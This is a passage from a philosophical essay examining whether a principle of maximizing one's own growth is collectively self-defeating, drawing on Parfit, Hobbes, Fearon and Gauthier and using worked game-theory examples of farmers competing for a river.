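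In his simplest case, each of two people can either promote their own aim or do more for the other's. Ada and Ben, for example, might each have one free day and a skill that the other lacks. Each can work on their own farm, which adds 1 unit to their own growth, or on the other's farm, which adds 2 units to the other's growth. Each must choose without knowing what the other will do, and neither will have a later chance to return a favour.

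| | Ben works for himself | Ben works for Ada |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada works for herself** | Ada 1, Ben 1 (third-best for each) | Ada 3, Ben 0 (best for Ada, worst for Ben) |
| **Ada works for Ben** | Ada 0, Ben 3 (worst for Ada, best for Ben) | Ada 2, Ben 2 (second-best for each) |

Whatever Ben does, Ada gets 1 unit more by working for herself, and the same is true of Ben. But if both follow the universal version of self-expansion, they end up with 1 unit each, instead of the 2 each they would have if neither did.

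This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Parfit thinks real two-person cases are rare, because people usually meet again and can repay each other, but that cases with many people are extremely common. When the sea is overfished, each fisherman may do better by trying to catch more, but they all do worse if they all try. In a large group, one person's restraint is unlikely to change what most of the others do.

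### A contest for the river

A simple contest model shows how large the loss can be. Ten farmers compete for the river's 100 units of water by spending money on things like lawyers, watchmen or wider gates. Each farmer's share of the water equals her share of their total spending. For simplicity, each unit of water adds 1 unit of growth and each unit of spending removes 1.

Let *V* be the amount of water, *n* the number of farmers, *x* what Ada spends and *S* what the others spend in total. Her net growth is:

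*V* · *x* / (*x* + *S*) − *x*

As she spends more, each extra unit wins her less water. Calculus gives the gain from a small increase in spending as *V* · *S* / (*x* + *S*)² for each unit spent. She should keep spending until this equals the cost, which is 1. Since the farmers are all alike, they all spend the same amount in equilibrium, so *S* = (*n* − 1)*x* and total spending is *nx*. Substituting these gives:

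*V*(*n* − 1)*x* / (*nx*)² = 1, so *x* = *V*(*n* − 1) / *n*²

With 100 units of water and ten farmers, each farmer spends 100 × 9 / 100 = 9 on the contest and gets 10 units of water, for a net gain of 1. If they had shared the water equally without a contest, each would have kept all 10. No farmer can do better by changing only their own spending. For example, if the other nine spend 81 between them, Ada would net about 0.99 by spending either 8 or 10.

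Each farmer nets *V*/*n*², which is 1/*n* of an equal share. Two farmers would each keep half of what peaceful sharing would have given them, while ten would each keep a tenth. Doubling the river to 200 units would not reduce the proportion they waste, since each of the ten would spend 18 units and keep 2.

A self-expansionist might object that competition makes people stronger, so the spending isn't all lost. In this model, though, a partial return only leads the farmers to compete harder. If half of the spending comes back as skills that are useful elsewhere, each unit costs only half a unit, so the farmers spend 18 each instead of 9. Their real cost is still 9, and each still nets 1. The result would change only if the training were worth its full cost, and then the farmers would have reason to do it without a contest.

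Equal sharing is better for all ten, but it is unstable. If Ada spends 1 and nobody else spends anything, she gets the whole river and nets 99. Ben's best reply is then to spend 9, which gets him 90 units and a net gain of 81. The others have similar reasons to join in.

The contest fits Parfit's definition most closely if each farmer must spend either 9 or nothing. Ada's net growth is then as follows.

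| Other farmers who spend 9 | Ada spends 9 | Ada spends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 10 |
| One | 41 | 0 |
| Four | 11 | 0 |
| All nine | 1 | 0 |

Spending is better for Ada in every row. But if all ten spend, each gets 1, and if none do, each gets 10.

These figures depend on farmers getting water in proportion to the money they spend. If each farmer had a secure right to 8 units, only 20 units would be left to compete for, and each farmer would spend 1.8 and end up with 8.2. Parfit calls such solutions political because they change people's situation. He contrasts them with moral solutions, which change the people themselves, for example by making them more trustworthy or less willing to benefit from others' restraint while showing none themselves.

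### Choosing for everyone

The economist John Roemer describes one way people might reason differently. In what he calls a Kantian equilibrium, each person chooses the level of effort they would want everyone to choose. If all ten farmers spend the same amount *x*, each nets 10 − *x*, so each would want everyone to spend nothing. They would then share the river equally and keep 10 units each.

This test is less demanding than Kant's own, because Ada only has to ask which common level of spending would be best for her, not whether she can will her maxim as a law. But she can't act on the answer and also maximize her own growth, because once she expects the other nine to spend nothing, she can get 99 by spending 1.

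Roemer also has a rule for people who start from different levels. Each asks whether she would like everyone to raise or lower their effort in the same proportion. If Ada spends 11 and the other nine spend 1 each, she gets 55 units of water and they get 5 each. If everyone halved their spending, the shares would stay the same and all ten would be better off, as they would be with each further halving. Repeated halving would eliminate almost all the waste, but Ada would still get more than half the river.

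### Advice for each person and a code for all

Parfit does not think self-defeat refutes self-interest as a theory of what is rational for an individual to do. In the contest, each farmer who spends 9 does better than if she had spent nothing. The other nine farmers' spending harms her. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, compares someone who holds the theory to an investment adviser or a sports coach. Neither promises a client that the advice will work better if everyone else follows it too.

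If it is rational for Ada to maximize her growth, it is rational for everyone, but Parfit thinks it doesn't follow that the theory ought to succeed when everyone follows it. He distinguishes universal theories, which apply to everyone, from collective theories, which are meant to succeed when everyone follows them. Self-interest is universal but not collective. The same is true of the advice "Arrive early to get a good seat." It is sound for every concertgoer, but if they all take it, they wait longer and get no better seats.

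Parfit adds that if people were choosing a code to teach in schools, self-interest would lead them to vote for some version of morality instead. The farmers would similarly have reason to vote against teaching people to maximize their own growth. Medlin's egoist kept quiet because converting others would leave her with less water, but in the farmers' case the converts would lose too.

The universal version of self-expansion is therefore safe as a claim about rationality, but it is more vulnerable as a morality, which Parfit calls "essentially a collective code". On his account, a morality is an answer to how we should all act, and a bad result when everyone acts on it counts against it. Kantians accept something like this, as do people who think of morality as rules that members of a society would agree to.

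Parfit also has an argument for people who don't hold such a view. The aims a morality gives people are supposed to matter, since otherwise it would be a set of pointless rules for testing obedience. If Ada thinks farmers ought to grow because their growth matters, she can't dismiss the fact that the principle leaves each of them with 1 unit instead of 10. The argument doesn't assume she cares about the valley's total growth, because her own growth is among the losses.

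Parfit makes a similar objection to common-sense morality, arguing that it is self-defeating when it requires parents to put their own children first. Two parents who can't communicate may each be able to save either their own child from some harm or the other's child from a greater one. If both save their own child, both children suffer the greater harm. He concludes that common-sense morality needs revising, so a self-expansionist gains little by pointing out that common-sense morality has the same problem.

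Adams doubts that a morality has to pass Parfit's test. He finds it "implausibly romantic" to judge a theory by what would happen if everyone followed it with perfect success, since nobody expects that to happen. He thinks it is fairer to ask what would happen if a society publicly encouraged the theory and taught it to children. The results could be very different, because people would misunderstand it, ignore it or follow it badly.

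That correction is reasonable, but the contest remains a problem for self-expansion. Suppose the valley's school teaches the principle and only five of the ten farmers follow it. By the same formula, with *n* = 5, each of the five spends 16, gets 20 units of water and nets 4. The other five spend nothing and get nothing. The average net gain across all ten is 2 units, which is better than the 1 unit each would net if all ten followed the principle but far below the 10 each could have had.

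Another of Adams's objections concerns a doctor who aims to do the best for the patient in front of her, even if this means doing less for her patients over her whole career. Adams doesn't see why her morality fails in its own terms if following it produces a worse outcome overall, since it never required her to produce the best one. But a principle of growing *as far as one can* does require an outcome, the greatest amount of growth, so Ada could use this defence only by changing her aim from having grown to doing something about her growth herself.

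### Growing by one's own effort

Parfit considers roughly this kind of aim when he imagines a theory on which each person aims to advance his interests *himself*, not just to have them advanced. He suggests that someone who crudely misread Nietzsche might hold this aim and value "the fiercest self-reliance", so he calls it sub-Nietzschean. This aim changes which choice is better in the case of the two free days. If Ada and Ben work on each other's farms, each gets 2 units of growth, but none of it through his or her own effort. By this measure, both do better working for themselves.

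The change does not fully remove self-defeat. In another of Parfit's cases, each of two parents aims to benefit her child herself. Nobody else can do this for her, but someone else can help her do it. Each parent can either enable herself to give her own child some benefit or enable the other parent to give hers a greater one. If both enable themselves, each can do less for her own child than if they had enabled each other.

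The same can happen with growth. Ada might spend an evening sharpening her own tools and so achieve 1 more unit of growth by her own work. Or she might lend Ben a tool he lacks, which lets him achieve 2 more by his. Suppose Ben has the same choice. Each will achieve more *by their own work* if both lend than if neither does. Yet each does better still by borrowing without lending, so if both follow the aim, neither lends.

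Ada could avoid this by not counting any growth that depended on help. She would then have to leave out whatever she learned from a teacher or a book, and most of what she can do with language. The aim would no longer be self-defeating in these cases, but only because it would include so little of what people normally call growth.

### Whether every morality is sometimes self-defeating

Budolfson (2024) rejects Parfit's test in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, arguing that every plausible morality sometimes fails it. Campbell and Torpman (2024) include the full paper in *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*. One of his examples is a stampede in which some people will get hurt unless everyone stops at once. Clearly not everyone will stop, and anyone who does will be severely injured without helping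 anybody, so each person ought to keep running, even though it would be better if they all stopped.

In a more exact example, 1,000 people sit in separate booths and choose between A and B. If all choose A, each gets 99 units of good, and if all choose B, each gets 100. If the choices are split, each person who chose A gets 10 and each person who chose B loses 100,000. Budolfson thinks everyone ought to choose A, because everyone can see that A is the safe choice and that others will see this too. If everyone does choose A, each is certain to get one unit less than if all had chosen B.

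Parfit's own distinctions suggest a reply. If everyone had chosen B, each would also have made the best choice given what the others did. On his view, a theory that permits either result is indeterminate, which means it fails to direct people toward the best outcome but doesn't direct them away from it. Budolfson answers that this reply considers the choices only after people have made them. A person in a booth has to decide beforehand, when she has every reason to expect the others to choose A.

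Even if Budolfson is right, his examples differ from the farmers' contest because reliable assurance about what others will do would solve the problem in them. The runners have nothing to gain from running if everyone else stops, and someone in a booth who knew that the other 999 would choose B would choose B too. Such assurance would make the farmers' problem worse, because if Ada knew that the other nine would spend nothing, she could get 91 by spending 9, compared with 10 if she held back. Perhaps no morality can avoid the stampede, but a morality that gave Ada's neighbours some weight would count against spending in the contest, whereas the universal version requires it.

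Budolfson also discusses pollution, where each person does better by not cutting emissions but all do worse if nobody cuts them. He thinks that if people are obliged to cut their emissions, the reason must be something other than self-defeat, such as the harm emissions do. A critic of self-expansion could similarly drop Parfit's argument and object that Ada's spending harms Ben by leaving him with less water. That objection is simpler, and it would still apply if Ada were the only one spending. But it depends on a concern for Ben that the universal version doesn't include.

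Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, defends self-defeating theories more generally. He thinks it is consistent to hold that Ada ought to spend and that the ten farmers ought not to. The judgment about Ada takes the other farmers' choices as given, while the judgment about all ten compares whole patterns of choices. Only the judgment about Ada can guide her, because she can't choose for the others.

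Fullhart's most persuasive example is a dictatorship that controls its 100,000 subjects with electronic bracelets. One afternoon the bracelets stop working for a few minutes. If everybody took theirs off, they could overthrow the regime, but if anyone keeps one on, those who took theirs off will face torture and execution. They have no time to talk. It would be best if they all revolted, yet it seems cruel to insist that any one of them take that risk.

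Fullhart's conclusion concerns theories of what people ought to do all things considered. He allows that morality might have to meet a further condition, such as working as a collective code. His argument therefore supports someone who presents self-expansion as a claim about what each person has most reason to do, but it does not show that the claim would be acceptable as a morality.

### Revising the principle

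Parfit would keep the theory's aims and change what people should do when pursuing them is self-defeating. He proposes two main revisions:

- **R1.** When the theory is self-defeating, we should all ideally do what would make each of us achieve our own aims better.
- **R2.** Each of us should do our part if we believe that at least *k* people will, where *k* is the smallest number whose joint effort leaves each of them better off than if nobody had made it.

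For example, the farmers' canal might need dredging. A farmer who spends a week dredging gives up 4 units of growth and adds 1 unit to every farm, including her own. Each dredger therefore nets the number of dredgers minus 4. Four would break even and five would gain 1 unit each, so *k*, the smallest number who gain by dredging together, is 5. Under R2, Ada should dredge if she believes that at least four others will, although she would net 3 units more by staying at home.

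R2 is less helpful in the contest. If nine farmers spend nothing and one spends even a little, that farmer gets the whole river. So *k* is ten, and Ada has a duty to hold back only if she trusts every one of her neighbours to do the same.

Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, adapts these revisions to theories whose only rule is to bring about the best outcome as ranked from the agent's own point of view. His main example comes from Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau. Charlie and Debbie each have an urge that will lead them to kill three children. Each also has a drug that would prevent one killing if its owner takes it, or two if the other person does. If each must minimize the killings they personally commit, both take their own drug and each kills two children. If they had exchanged drugs, each would have killed one.

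Such a theory cannot include a separate rule about cooperation, so Hammerton changes how it ranks outcomes. Outcomes in which everyone cooperates now rank above all others. When some people won't cooperate, outcomes in which the agent is one of at least *k* cooperators rank above all those in which she is not.

The universal version of self-expansion is a theory of this kind, since each agent ranks outcomes by her own growth. Hammerton's change would end its self-defeat, but Ada would have to rank 10 units when everyone cooperates above 91 units when only she spends. In the dredging case, she would have to prefer netting 1 unit as one of five dredgers to getting 5 units while five others dredged. Her ranking would then depend on whether she did her part as well as on how much she grew, and doing her part would sometimes count for more.

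Hammerton expects some critics to call these additions ad hoc. He answers that it is reasonable to make small changes to a theory to meet a serious objection, and that it is a mistake to consider only the effects of single acts and ignore what people do together. He adds that common-sense morality may already contain the rules it needs. Adams similarly points out that most people already think it unfair when some fishermen go on fishing freely while others hold back. Defenders of self-expansion can't use this last defence, because a principle of maximizing one's own growth contains no rule against taking advantage of other people's restraint.

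Unlike the total version, the revised principle, R1, still gives Ada a special concern for her own growth. When Ada's soil doubled the value of every unit of water, the total version required the other nine to give her the whole river. R1 does not require this, since they would lose by it. It calls for restraint only where each person grows more as a result. But it gives up the demand to grow as far as one can, which was the most distinctive part of the original principle. "Grow as far as you can without spoiling a scheme that helps everyone grow" is much easier to defend, but most critics of self-expansion would object little to it.

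It also leaves open how to divide the gains. All ten farmers do better than in the contest if they get 10 units each, but also if Ada gets 55 and the others get 5 each. The problem is worse if Ada is stronger. Suppose she already has guards and a dam, so each unit of spending costs her only a tenth of what it costs the others. In the same model, she then gains about 81 units net from the contest, and each of the others gains about 0.01. Equal sharing would leave her far worse off, so R1 does not require it. Parfit admits a similar exception for rich people with bodyguards, who could accept a world in which nobody helped strangers. Giving Ada 82 units and the others 2 each would make all ten better off than fighting, and it would satisfy R1.

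## Hobbes's war of all against all and peace out of self-interest

The farmers who competed for the river spent money on lawyers, watchmen and wider gates, but they didn't kill one another. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people in a state of nature, with no government or enforced law above them, would be at war, "every man against every man", even if most of them would rather live quietly. If he was right, farmers who all try to grow without limit may destroy most of what they need for growing. But he also thought self-interest could lead people to peace, and if so, the farmers may learn to restrain themselves without a separate principle of fairness.

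### How rivalry turns into war

Hobbes did not number his premises, but chapter 13 of *Leviathan* relies on roughly these:

1. People are nearly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with the help of allies.
2. There is not always enough of what people want, and some of it can't be shared.
3. People who want the same thing compete for it, and because they are nearly equal, each has some hope of winning.
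4. Knowing this, they distrust one another, and the safest thing to do is to strike first.
5. They want others to value them as highly as they value themselves, and will fight over an insult.
6. No common power keeps them in awe.

Hobbes called competition, "diffidence" (distrust) and glory the three main causes of quarrel. By war he meant a known readiness to fight, whether or not anyone is fighting, so the valley could be at war for a whole summer even if nobody fired a shot. He compared war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than just a shower or two.

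Such a war ruins the conditions for growth. Nobody plants much, because others may take the harvest. Hobbes added that there would be no navigation, large buildings, knowledge of the earth, arts, or letters.

The premise about scarcity is only implicit. Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, argues that Hobbes needs it but that a partial shortage is enough, such as one dry year or one poor district. People will then sometimes face situations like the earlier drought, when there was only enough water to keep one of two people alive. Eggers describes the resulting fights as zero-sum games in which cooperation isn't possible. Once people know that such situations arise, they try to build up reserves, which gives them a reason to attack even peaceful neighbours. Fear also makes the shortage worse, because farmers who expect to be robbed produce less.

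Equality is just as important. If one farmer could easily defeat the other nine together, she would conquer them and soon become their common power, though not one they would have chosen.

### Power after power

Hobbes attributed to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power". This sounds like More's boundless expansion, but Hobbes gave a more defensive reason in chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, *Of the Difference of Manners*. Some people hope for greater pleasures, but even a person content with moderate power "cannot assure the power and means to live well" without acquiring more.

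Suppose Ben and Ada each want only a secure supply of water. Ben needs only 8 units a season and has them, but he builds a reservoir because a neighbour might divert the river next year. The stored water is worth stealing, so he hires guards. Ada can't tell whether the guards are there to protect Ben's water or to take hers, so she hires some too.

In *The Elements of Law* (1640), Hobbes defined power as the excess of one person's power over another's. This definition makes the race endless, because equal powers cancel out. If Ada has 6 guards and Ben has 4, her excess is 2. If each hires 4 more, her excess is still 2, but 8 people who could have been farming are now guarding. Hobbes also counted riches, rank, friends and knowledge as power, so on this definition even knowledge is positional. If Ada's watering schedule spreads to all ten farms, everyone has better crops, but Ada has no more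 power over Ben.

A small lead can also grow. In a passage of *Leviathan* quoted in the magazine First Things, Hobbes compared power to fame, which increases "as it proceeds", and to heavy bodies that speed up as they move. If he was right, Ben can't safely ignore Ada's two extra guards.

### What a duty to grow adds to the argument

The universal version of self-expansion gives the premise about competition its strongest form. Hobbes had to explain why people who "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds" would invade their neighbours. That explanation is unnecessary if every farmer ought to have as much water as possible, because then nobody is at ease within modest bounds.

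The duty also changes Hobbes's premise about distrust. His moderate farmer strikes first because she doesn't know what her neighbour is like, but if everyone openly follows the universal version of the duty, she does know. Schaefer and Sohn point out in *Unravelling into war* (2021) that someone who is certain of facing an aggressor attacks out of prudence, not distrust.

But the duty does not make people equal in strength or abolish the police. It creates scarcity only when growth needs rival goods that run short, and it makes people care about glory only if growth includes standing above others. A critic who says that universal self-expansion leads to a war of all against all therefore has to add most of Hobbes's premises. In a valley with good courts, for example, ambitious farmers might sue one another instead of fighting.

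Hobbes also gave people in the state of nature a right to everything, "even to one another's body", but no duty to take it. He distinguished a right, which is a liberty to do something or not, from a law, which binds. People can lay down a liberty in exchange for peace. But if Ada has a duty to take the river, promising Ben not to take it does not release her. She can keep the promise only if keeping it makes her grow more than breaking it would, and the same holds for any peace agreement between growth-seekers.

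### Two games for the state of nature

Since the 1960s, philosophers have used game theory to check whether war follows from Hobbes's premises. John Rawls and David Gauthier compared the state of nature to a Prisoner's Dilemma. The numbers in the table below are units of growth, with Ada's first.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Ben holds back | Ben attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
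| **Ada attacks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

As with the two free days, each person does better by choosing selfishly, whatever the other does, so if Ada and Ben meet only once, war is inevitable. Schaefer and Sohn object that this makes war too easy to explain, because both players would attack even a neighbour they knew to be harmless. The model therefore leaves out both fear and Hobbes's moderate people.

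Moehler (2009), in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, argues for a game in which both players like peace best. The only change needed is to lower the reward for attacking someone who holds back from 5 to 2.

| Assurance game | Ben holds back | Ben attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Ada attacks** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ada now does best by doing whatever Ben does. Peace and war are both equilibria, so war is possible but not inevitable. Her choice depends on how far she trusts Ben to hold back. If she thinks he will do so with probability *p*, she can expect 3*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from attacking, so she should hold back if *p* is above one half. But if an undefended farmer is likely to die, 0 is far too high a payoff for holding back while Ben attacks. If that payoff is −8 instead, Ada should hold back only if she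 is more than 90% sure that Ben will too.

Eggers thinks the fear of death is enough to make Hobbes's moderates attack, because they will choose whatever avoids the worst outcome. Few people follow such an extreme policy, since most accept a small risk of death when they cross a road. Schaefer and Sohn add that real people can talk, signal their intentions and take turns, which makes the peaceful equilibrium easier to reach.

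Hobbes, however, described more than one kind of person. Dodds and Shoemaker, in *Why We Can't All Just Get Along* (2002), distinguish dominators, who act as if in a Prisoner's Dilemma, from moderates, who act as if in an assurance game. A dominator attacks whatever the other person does, so a moderate who meets one does better to attack too.

A few dominators can be enough to end peace for everyone. Suppose the first of the ten farmers always attacks, the second attacks if at least one other farmer does, the third if at least two others do, and so on. The first farmer's attack provokes the second, their attacks provoke the third, and soon all ten are fighting, although the other nine would have kept the peace if the first had. Schaefer and Sohn describe a computer simulation by Peter Vanderschraaf in which players learn from experience, and even a tiny proportion of dominators tends to drive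 the whole population to war. War breaks out in Vanderschraaf's model only if there are some dominators. In Schaefer and Sohn's own model, war can break out without them, because players care how their holdings compare with other people's, and uncertainty about how much others care is enough to make trust break down.

Growth-seekers could be in either game. If growth means land and water, taking Ben's share gives Ada more than living beside him, and they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If Ada learns a lot from Ben and sells him half her crops, defeating him might bring her only 2 units instead of the 3 she gets from peace. A duty to maximize growth then requires her to prefer peace, as long as she can trust him. Unlike a dominator, she gains nothing from conquest itself.

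### Bargaining instead of fighting

Both tables leave out the option of dividing the river. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argues that because both sides suffer losses when they fight, rational rivals should normally be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In his example, two people can share $100 in any way they agree on, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31.

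More generally, suppose Ada would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cause losses of *a* for her and *b* for Ben, measured as fractions of the prize. If neither likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer peace whenever her share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. The settlement need not be fair. If Ada has an 80% chance of winning 100 units and each side would lose 20 by fighting, war is worth 60 to her and nothing to Ben, so she can demand anything up to the whole river and Ben has no better alternative. Rawls objected to letting this kind of threat advantage determine what is just.

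On Fearon's account, rivalry alone does not explain war. We also have to explain why the rivals failed to reach a bargain, and he gives three possible reasons.

The two sides may disagree about who would win. If each side is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 satisfies both. They could compare their strength openly, but each has a motive to mislead the other. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders believed Japan would not dare to attack them. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew their own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it simply announced this, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

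The prize may also be hard to divide, as a throne is. Fearon doubts that this is often the real obstacle, since rivals can pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Ada could be water-master in even years and Ben in odd ones. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that even when a prize is indivisible, there are agreements that both sides prefer to fighting, but that neither side can be sure the other will keep them. If Ben lost the draw for water-master, he might fight for the post anyway.

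Fearon's remaining explanation is this same inability to make binding commitments. He imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise. In the $100 example, suppose that whoever attacks first wins three times out of four. A surprise attack is then worth $75 − $20 = $55 to each side. Since no division gives both sides $55, at least one will be tempted to attack. If the first attacker wins only 65% of the time, a surprise attack is worth $45, and an equal split of $50 each can hold.

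Bargains are especially fragile when the thing in dispute affects future bargaining power, as in Powell's examples of the Golan Heights and the fate of Czechoslovakia at Munich. A concession makes the rival stronger, and the rival may then ask for more. Much of what self-expansionists compete for has this effect. If Ben gives up 10 units of water this season, Ada can use them to feed more guards next season, and her principle gives her a reason to use the guards.

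Better information does not always help. Powell notes that after Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became increasingly confident that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy. Ben might reach the same conclusion about Ada by reading her principle, because it has no upper limit and so no concession will be the last.

### Hobbes's terms of peace

Hobbes's solution was a set of rules, which he called laws of nature, and a government strong enough to enforce them. He thought people could discover the rules by asking what would best preserve their lives. The first is to seek peace wherever there is hope of it, and otherwise to use every advantage of war. The second is to give up one's right to everything, provided others do the same, and to accept only as much liberty against them as one would allow them against oneself. If the others refused, anyone who gave up this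 right would be open to attack.

*Of Other Laws of Nature*, chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, adds that people must keep their agreements and treat one another as equals. Nobody entering into peace may keep a right that he would not want everyone else to keep. Hobbes called breaking this rule *pleonexia*, Greek for "a desire of more than their share". The individual version of self-expansion plainly breaks it. A follower of the universal version might say that she is happy for everyone to keep the right to take the whole river, but then nobody has given up any right and the war continues.

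Another of Hobbes's rules condemns people who keep things superfluous to them but necessary to others. A maximizer can say this rule never applies to her, because no water is superfluous if more water always means more growth. Hobbes would have considered her one of the people who cause wars.

Hobbes thought the rules had to be enforced. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words," he wrote in chapter 17. Ten farmers who want to grow have a good reason to set up a government, since they can hardly grow without one. Their enthusiasm for it depends on what they want more of. In chapter 11 he describes people who desire knowledge as willing to obey a common power, because study needs leisure and therefore protection, while people who are ambitious for military command tend to keep quarrels going. The ruler will have more power than anyone else in the valley, so farmers who want to maximize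 power will agree that there should be a ruler and then fight over who it should be.

### The Foole

Hobbes considered an objection from someone he called the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. In the Foole's most tempting case, he gains so much from the breach that he no longer needs to fear other people's power, as when someone seizes a kingdom. *The Fool's Heart and Hobbes' Head* (2010) observes that the Foole uses Hobbes's own principle of self-interest, which makes his objection hard to dismiss.

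Hobbes replied that we should judge a choice by what a person could reasonably expect from it. If Ada breaks an agreement and gets away with it, her luck doesn't make the choice wise. Nobody can survive a state of war without allies, and allies who learn that she thinks it reasonable to deceive them will not keep her. If they do keep her, they do so by mistake, and she can't rely on other people's mistakes. Hobbes also thought that a rebel who tries to seize a kingdom cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and that if he does succeed, he teaches others to overthrow him in the same way.

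The reply is convincing for people who depend on one another and can find out who cheats. It is weaker if Ada breaks agreements secretly, since she then declares nothing. The answer about kingdoms is a prediction that could be wrong in a particular case. Moehler defends Hobbes's conclusion that the sovereign must always punish the Foole who defects in an established society, if necessary by exclusion or death. But a sovereign can do this only while the Foole is weaker.

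### When restraint pays

Repeated games make Hobbes's reply more precise. Suppose Ada and Ben play the Prisoner's Dilemma above every season, with no known last season. Each values a unit of growth next season as much as *w* units this season, where *w* is between 0 and 1. This weight may be low because a farmer is impatient or because the two may never meet again. Ben's policy is to hold back until Ada attacks, then attack in every later season.

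If Ada always holds back, she gets 3 units each season:

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*)

If she attacks at once, she gets 5 units this season and 1 in each later one:

5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*)

Multiplying both totals by 1 − *w* shows that restraint is at least as good as attacking when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, that is, when *w* ≥ 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both policies are worth 6. At 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and attacking only 14. Someone like More, who hoped for an unlimited lifespan, would have a stronger reason than most people to keep the peace.

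This supports self-expansion, because Ada holds back without caring about Ben. But the calculation assumes that Ben starts peacefully. If he attacks every season whatever she does, her best response is to attack every season too, and this is also an equilibrium. Schaefer and Sohn conclude that an endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma predicts neither war nor peace. It only shows that patient people *can* keep the peace if they expect it of one another.

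### A breach that ends the game

The calculation also assumes that Ben can always retaliate. Suppose instead that a single attack lets Ada seize the dam, disarm Ben and control the river for good. She gets 5 units in the first season and 4 in every season after that:

5 + 4*w* + 4*w*² + … = 5 + 4*w* / (1 − *w*)

Restraint is still worth 3 / (1 − *w*). It would be at least as good only if 3 ≥ 5 − *w*, which requires *w* ≥ 2. Since *w* is always below 1, restraint is worse at every weight.

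| Weight on the next season | Total from restraint | Total from taking control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 41 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 401 |

A patient Ada is now more tempted, because she cares more about all the later seasons in which she would get 4 instead of 3. Fearon makes the same point about the gunslingers. The prospect of future meetings can't deter them from attacking, however long they expect to live side by side, because the one who trusts may not survive to retaliate. If Ben could also seize the dam, each would have a further reason to strike first.

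Restraint can be better for Ada at some weight *w* only if permanent control brings her less than the 3 units a season that she gets from peace. For example, Ben may be a good engineer, and a valley run by guards may produce so little that Ada would get only 2 units a season after her victory. Restraint is then at least as good for her as attacking if *w* is at least two thirds.

Restraint can also pay if the attack might fail. Suppose attacking brings Ada 5 units this season whether or not it wins her control, but it wins control only half the time and otherwise leads to endless war at 1 unit a season. She can then expect an average of 2.5 units in each later season, so restraint pays if *w* is at least 0.8. If the chance of success is two thirds or more, restraint again fails at every weight. Hobbes's answer about kingdoms is in effect that the chance is always low. His premise of equality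 supports this, since even a conqueror is vulnerable while asleep. But that premise describes human beings as they are, and a principle of unlimited growth gives every agent a reason to become an exception to it.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

Gauthier tried to show that self-interested people could keep agreements without a sovereign to frighten them. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he asked what kind of person it is rational to become. A straightforward maximizer breaks an agreement whenever doing so benefits her. A constrained maximizer keeps agreements with people who are disposed to do the same, as long as she expects to do better than if nobody cooperated, and she doesn't cooperate with anyone else. Her advantage over the straightforward maximizer is that other people accept her as a partner.

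This works only if people can tell the two kinds apart to some extent. Gauthier assumed that we are "translucent", meaning that others can detect our intentions, but not perfectly. Suppose half the people in the valley are constrained, and everyone meets a random stranger once, with the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two constrained people recognise each other 80% of the time and get 3 each. When they don't, both attack and get 1 each. When a constrained person meets a straightforward maximizer, she mistakes him for a constrained person 20% of the time, and then she gets 0 and he gets 5. When she recognises him, both get 1. Two straightforward maximizers also get 1 each. On average, constrained people get 1.7 and straightforward maximizers get 1.4, so constrained people do better. If she makes that mistake 40% of the time, constrained people get 1.6 and straightforward maximizers get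 1.8.

Gauthier's conclusion therefore depends on how easily people can see through one another. The philosopher Celeste Friend objected that people often become easier to read as trust grows, so translucency may result from cooperation rather than explain how it starts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related doubt. If Ada behaves for long enough as if other people had weight, they will usually cooperate with her whether or not she means it. By staying an egoist, she also keeps the option of defecting when a very large gain comes along, such as permanent control of the river.

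A committed self-expansionist could still accept Gauthier's argument while she is weak. If her neighbours can read her character and see that she would seize the dam, they may refuse to let her near it. Under her own principle, she should then become someone who doesn't always act on that principle, and who keeps her word even when breaking it would bring her the most growth.

### Gauthier's version of Locke's proviso

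Constrained maximizers keep bargains, but a bargain can be bad from the start if one side has already robbed the other. Gauthier dealt with this by adapting a condition from John Locke, who held that people may take things from nature if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Gauthier's version forbids people to improve their own position through interaction that makes someone else's worse, unless this is the only way to avoid becoming worse off themselves. By this standard, Ada has made Ben worse off if he would have fared better without her.

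Suppose Ben has stored 20 units of water in a reservoir he built. If Ada takes 10 of them, she breaks the proviso, because he would have had all 20 if she had never existed. If she invents a better watering schedule and keeps it to herself, she does not break the proviso, because Ben is no worse off than he would be if she had never existed.

Gauthier thought rational people would accept this proviso because, once the force is gone, nobody has a reason to keep a bargain that merely confirms what someone took by force. In the contest for the river, if Ada had guards and a dam, she could make the others accept 2 units each while she took 82. They could refuse to continue this arrangement if she ever needed their willing cooperation. But as long as her guards stay loyal, she can still force the others to comply, so she has no selfish reason to respect the proviso.

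### Those with nothing to offer

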